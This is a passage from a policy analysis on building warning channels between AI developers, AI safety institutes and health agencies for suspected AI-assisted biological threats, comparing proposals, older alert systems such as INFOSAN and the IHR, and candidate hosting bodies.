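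The INHR recommendations have the backing of experts whose governments rarely agree on security. Their institutions include a biosafety research centre at Tianjin University, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, St Petersburg State University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The experts took part as individuals, so their agreement does not commit any government, but it does suggest that a list of contacts is among the least controversial things rival countries could set up.

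Health ministries' IHR Focal Points already make up half of this list, but AI bodies have no equivalent. Each AI institute and large developer would need a duty officer who is able and authorized to explain a finding at night. A country with no AI institute could give the task to its Focal Point or to a regional body such as Africa CDC, which could also sort warnings for several small ministries.

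### How much to say

A health agency needs little more than the likely biological agent, the region, the date, the sender's level of confidence and a number to call. It does not need the user's conversation with the model, which might teach a reader something dangerous. A hospital needs even less, perhaps only a request to send in certain samples.

Hersman proposes that senders prepare versions of a warning at different levels of secrecy, with a small group of cleared specialists handling the full version. American export control rules make this harder because they restrict the sharing of technical information that could help someone make a weapon. A company that passes on a detailed finding may risk civil or criminal penalties, so saying nothing can be legally safer. Hersman wants a safe harbour, a legal protection for companies that share in good faith, and notes that Congress created one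 for cybersecurity information in 2015. Limiting the message to the pathogen family and the region would reduce the legal risk, though a company would still want written assurance.

Leaks to hostile governments are harder to prevent. If a suspected user works for a state weapons programme, a warning to that state's health ministry could alert the programme that it has been noticed. The sender must therefore be able to choose who receives each warning, and might tell neighbouring countries but not the one where the user lives. Doctors there would then get no early warning, although their patients would be the first to suffer from an accident. Once patients appear or an agent has escaped, the sender should tell that country's doctors, whatever its government has been doing.

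### Joint assessment and information coming back

A developer, a virologist and a security analyst can each judge a different part of a warning, so they should talk before anyone alerts hospitals, though they may have only a few hours. The Frontier Model Forum advises against deadlines that assume a full investigation, because such deadlines produce premature and unreliable reports. The first message could give only the facts and the sender's doubts, and a fuller assessment could follow within a day or two.

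Health agencies also need to send information to the people who test models. In the invented case, a search of developers' records on day 10 would have found the banned user within hours, but only if the records still existed. Users in one of Anthropic's cases reached its models through a service that kept no data, and the company argues that safe access to strong biological abilities requires keeping some. Privacy advocates could reasonably reply that a company should not store millions of innocent people's questions in case of an outbreak. Storing only flagged biological requests for a fixed period would be a narrower solution.

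Health agencies should also tell the developer when nothing happened after a warning. A developer that never learns what came of its warnings can't tell whether it sends too many. Details of a real outbreak could also help AI institutes decide which laboratory problems to include in their tests.

Governments have some reason to fear that others will see this exchange as spying. In 2011 the CIA used a fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan to search for Osama bin Laden. Militants used it to justify attacks on polio vaccinators, and families became more suspicious of real campaigns. The White House later promised that the CIA would stop using vaccination programmes this way. An AI warning channel would need a similar written promise that health workers would not look for a suspect or pass on patients' names, and that AI bodies would receive in return only facts such as the pathogen, the region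 and the dates.

Exercises would show which of these arrangements work. NTI's *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks* describes one at the Munich Security Conference, with a scenario in which extremists used AI tools to engineer a virus that killed 60 million people. An exercise of that size can persuade ministers that the subject deserves funding, but it is less useful for testing whether a duty officer in one country can reach a laboratory director in another. That requires a smaller exercise with an ambiguous message and no patients. The organisers should sometimes make the warning false to see whether anyone overreacts. Hersman also recommends exercises between companies and officials that cover both daily work and a crisis.

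### Three older alert systems

WHO already has a legal basis for bringing a specialist body into an outbreak. Under Article 6 of the IHR, it must immediately inform the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) when a notification it receives concerns the agency's work. The amended text, in a document from the Council of the European Union, extends this clause to other intergovernmental organisations. But no intergovernmental organisation is responsible for dangerous AI models. The network of AI institutes is an informal group, and the Frontier Model Forum belongs to companies.

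Under the clause, information also goes from health officials to nuclear specialists, while an AI warning has to go the opposite way. A separate nuclear treaty covers that direction. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments agreed to notify one another and the IAEA of accidents that could send radiation across borders, and WHO later joined the treaty. AI and health bodies could likewise have one rule for each direction. The nuclear trigger would be harder to copy, because instruments can detect radiation within minutes, while testers may argue for weeks over whether a model has become dangerous.

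INFOSAN, the food safety network that WHO and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) have run since 2004, is closer to what an AI warning needs. Its members name an emergency contact and further contacts in ministries such as agriculture and trade. Alerts often concern a product before anyone in the receiving country is ill. In April 2022 the network sent a worldwide alert about chocolate linked to salmonella infections. The chocolate, made in a Belgian factory, had already reached shops in more than 100 countries. The contacts, the standard message and the focus on a product would transfer well to AI. Recalls would not, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. An AI warning might also help someone cause deliberate harm, a risk that food alerts rarely carry. Because INFOSAN is voluntary, some members take part much more actively than others.

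The animal health system offers a model for joint assessment. FAO, WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health launched the Global Early Warning System in 2006, during the spread of H5N1. Each organisation collects reports and checks them through its own official channels, and the three then compare their findings and assess the risk together. This would suit AI and health bodies, which do not want to merge their data. But the three organisations have largely the same member states, and vets and doctors can examine the same virus in a laboratory. An AI company's evidence is private, and a health official would often have to accept part of it without being able to check it.

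### A new body or better links?

Hersman wants the United States to create an AI Threat Fusion Center, where AI companies and intelligence agencies would exchange secret information, starting with biological risks. Companies would provide patterns of suspicious behaviour and findings about their models, but not records that identify users. Officials could not use this information to punish the companies, and the centre would have no part in spying abroad or police work at home. These limits would address many of the companies' fears.

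However, Hersman's plan includes agencies for intelligence, defence and AI testing but no health agency, so the centre could repeat the gap in the invented case despite being better equipped. Hersman would begin international work with the British AI Security Institute and the network of AI institutes, and later perhaps include the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States). Hersman acknowledges that most other countries know far less about these threats, and the hospital in the invented case is in one of those countries.

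Writing for the German Marshall Fund, Hanfling and Tewell take the opposite position. They would keep existing institutions and bring scientists, doctors and other technical experts into diplomatic work, so that people who trust each other can act quickly in a crisis. This is cheap and realistic, because an epidemiologist who knows a colleague abroad will often call before any official form arrives. But informal links depend on people knowing each other, and AI testers and epidemiologists mostly don't. Hanfling and Tewell also call the combined picture of disease data, technology and geopolitics "biological intelligence", a name that could make it harder for WHO to stay neutral.

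Other proposals concern forums, which develop good practice over months and years. The Global Health Security Agenda's 2024 *APP3 Statement on the Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity* supported NTI's idea for an international "AI-Bio Forum" to develop safeguards for models. NTI now runs the AIxBio Global Forum and wants to expand it so that companies, researchers and governments can share standards and tools. It also wants countries that invest in AI to set up national institutes with biosecurity as a core mission. Those institutes would provide the missing contacts on the AI side. Neither NTI nor the Global Health Security Agenda proposes that a forum carry urgent warnings, and a body that meets to discuss standards would need separate staff on call day and night to do so.

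The evidence supports using existing bodies as far as possible. The nuclear, food and animal health systems all added a contact list or a duty to organisations that already had staff and members. A new international organisation would need years of negotiation, and the slow progress of the pandemic and weapons talks suggests a quick agreement is unlikely. But somebody has to keep the list up to date, run the exercises and take responsibility when a message goes astray.

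### Possible hosts

On the health side, WHO has the strongest claim to run the channel. It reaches nearly every health ministry through the Focal Points and already deals with outbreaks of any cause. But its work on dangerous research is only advisory. WHO's 2022 *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* offers governments, funders, research institutions, publishers and scientists principles and practical tools for managing biosafety, laboratory security and dual-use research together. WHO's laboratory biosecurity guidance is also voluntary, and it covers what happens inside a laboratory, not what an AI developer sees on its servers.

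WHO's work on AI mostly concerns patient care. Its guidance on large general-purpose models, for example, contains more than 40 recommendations to governments, technology companies and medical workers on using such models properly in health. WHO staff could therefore advise a ministry on a diagnostic chatbot more readily than on a model that helps with virology, and they would need outside testers to interpret almost any AI warning. WHO has also lost US funding, and many governments would hesitate to send it secret material because it serves so many states.

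The BWC's support unit, by contrast, serves a treaty that covers biological weapons directly and counts China, Russia and the United States as members. But the unit has only a handful of staff, who mainly help states run meetings and exchange reports. INHR suggests a mechanism to give BWC members expert support on AI, which would fit the science body under negotiation in Geneva. These experts could explain a trend but not handle an urgent warning about one AI user.

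The network of AI institutes has the right technical staff, and several members already exchange sensitive results, so it would be the natural place to agree on how to describe a dangerous ability. But it has few members and includes no health agencies.

The G7 could act faster than a large organisation and already has a working group on bioweapons risks. Health ministers from the G7 countries, Mexico and the European Commission also founded the Global Health Security Initiative in 2001, after the September 11 attacks, to prepare for biological, chemical and nuclear terrorism. The Initiative, which WHO advises, may be the best place for a first trial because health ministries run it and it already covers deliberate attacks. However, countries outside it would still see it as a club of rich countries.

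A non-governmental body could include companies and experts from rival states without waiting for a treaty. The Frontier Model Forum already has the legal agreements and technical systems for companies to exchange warnings. But a health ministry may not trust an organisation that belongs to the companies whose models caused the concern. NTI and IBBIS are more independent, though they depend on donors and have no right to see classified findings.

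| Host | Mandate | Membership | Money | Secrecy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Outbreaks of any cause; advice on dual-use research | Nearly all states, but not the United States | Short since the US withdrawal | Can send states confidential health information; unsuited to classified intelligence | Strong among health ministries while it stays neutral |
| BWC support unit | Helps states run the treaty | 189 states, including China, Russia and the United States | A very small budget | Little capacity for secret material | Suffers from disputes between members |
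| Network of AI institutes | Methods for testing AI | Ten members, without China | Members' own budgets | Good between close allies | Strong inside, weak outside |
| G7 | Whatever its governments agree | Seven rich countries and the EU | Ample, but no permanent secretariat | Good | Weak among states outside it |
| Non-governmental body | Whatever its founders and donors choose | Open to companies and experts from any country | Donors or companies | No right to classified findings | Depends on who pays |

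The best host depends on the kind of warning. Findings about a model's ability could go through the network of AI institutes if each member included its public health agency in the briefings. A warning about a particular user should go directly between the national contacts of the countries concerned, because the sender needs to control who sees it. Once there is a pathogen or a patient, the matter belongs with WHO under existing rules, and the United States would have to be reached through its bilateral agreements.

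WHO and the AI network could jointly keep the contact list and run the exercises, much as WHO and FAO share the food network. This would need a few staff but no new treaty. Britain, Canada, Japan and Kenya belong to both bodies and could try it first. Including Kenya would test whether the channel works for a country that has had little influence over how developers build and test their models. Chinese officials could join the exercises through a neutral organisation before anyone decided whether they should receive real warnings.
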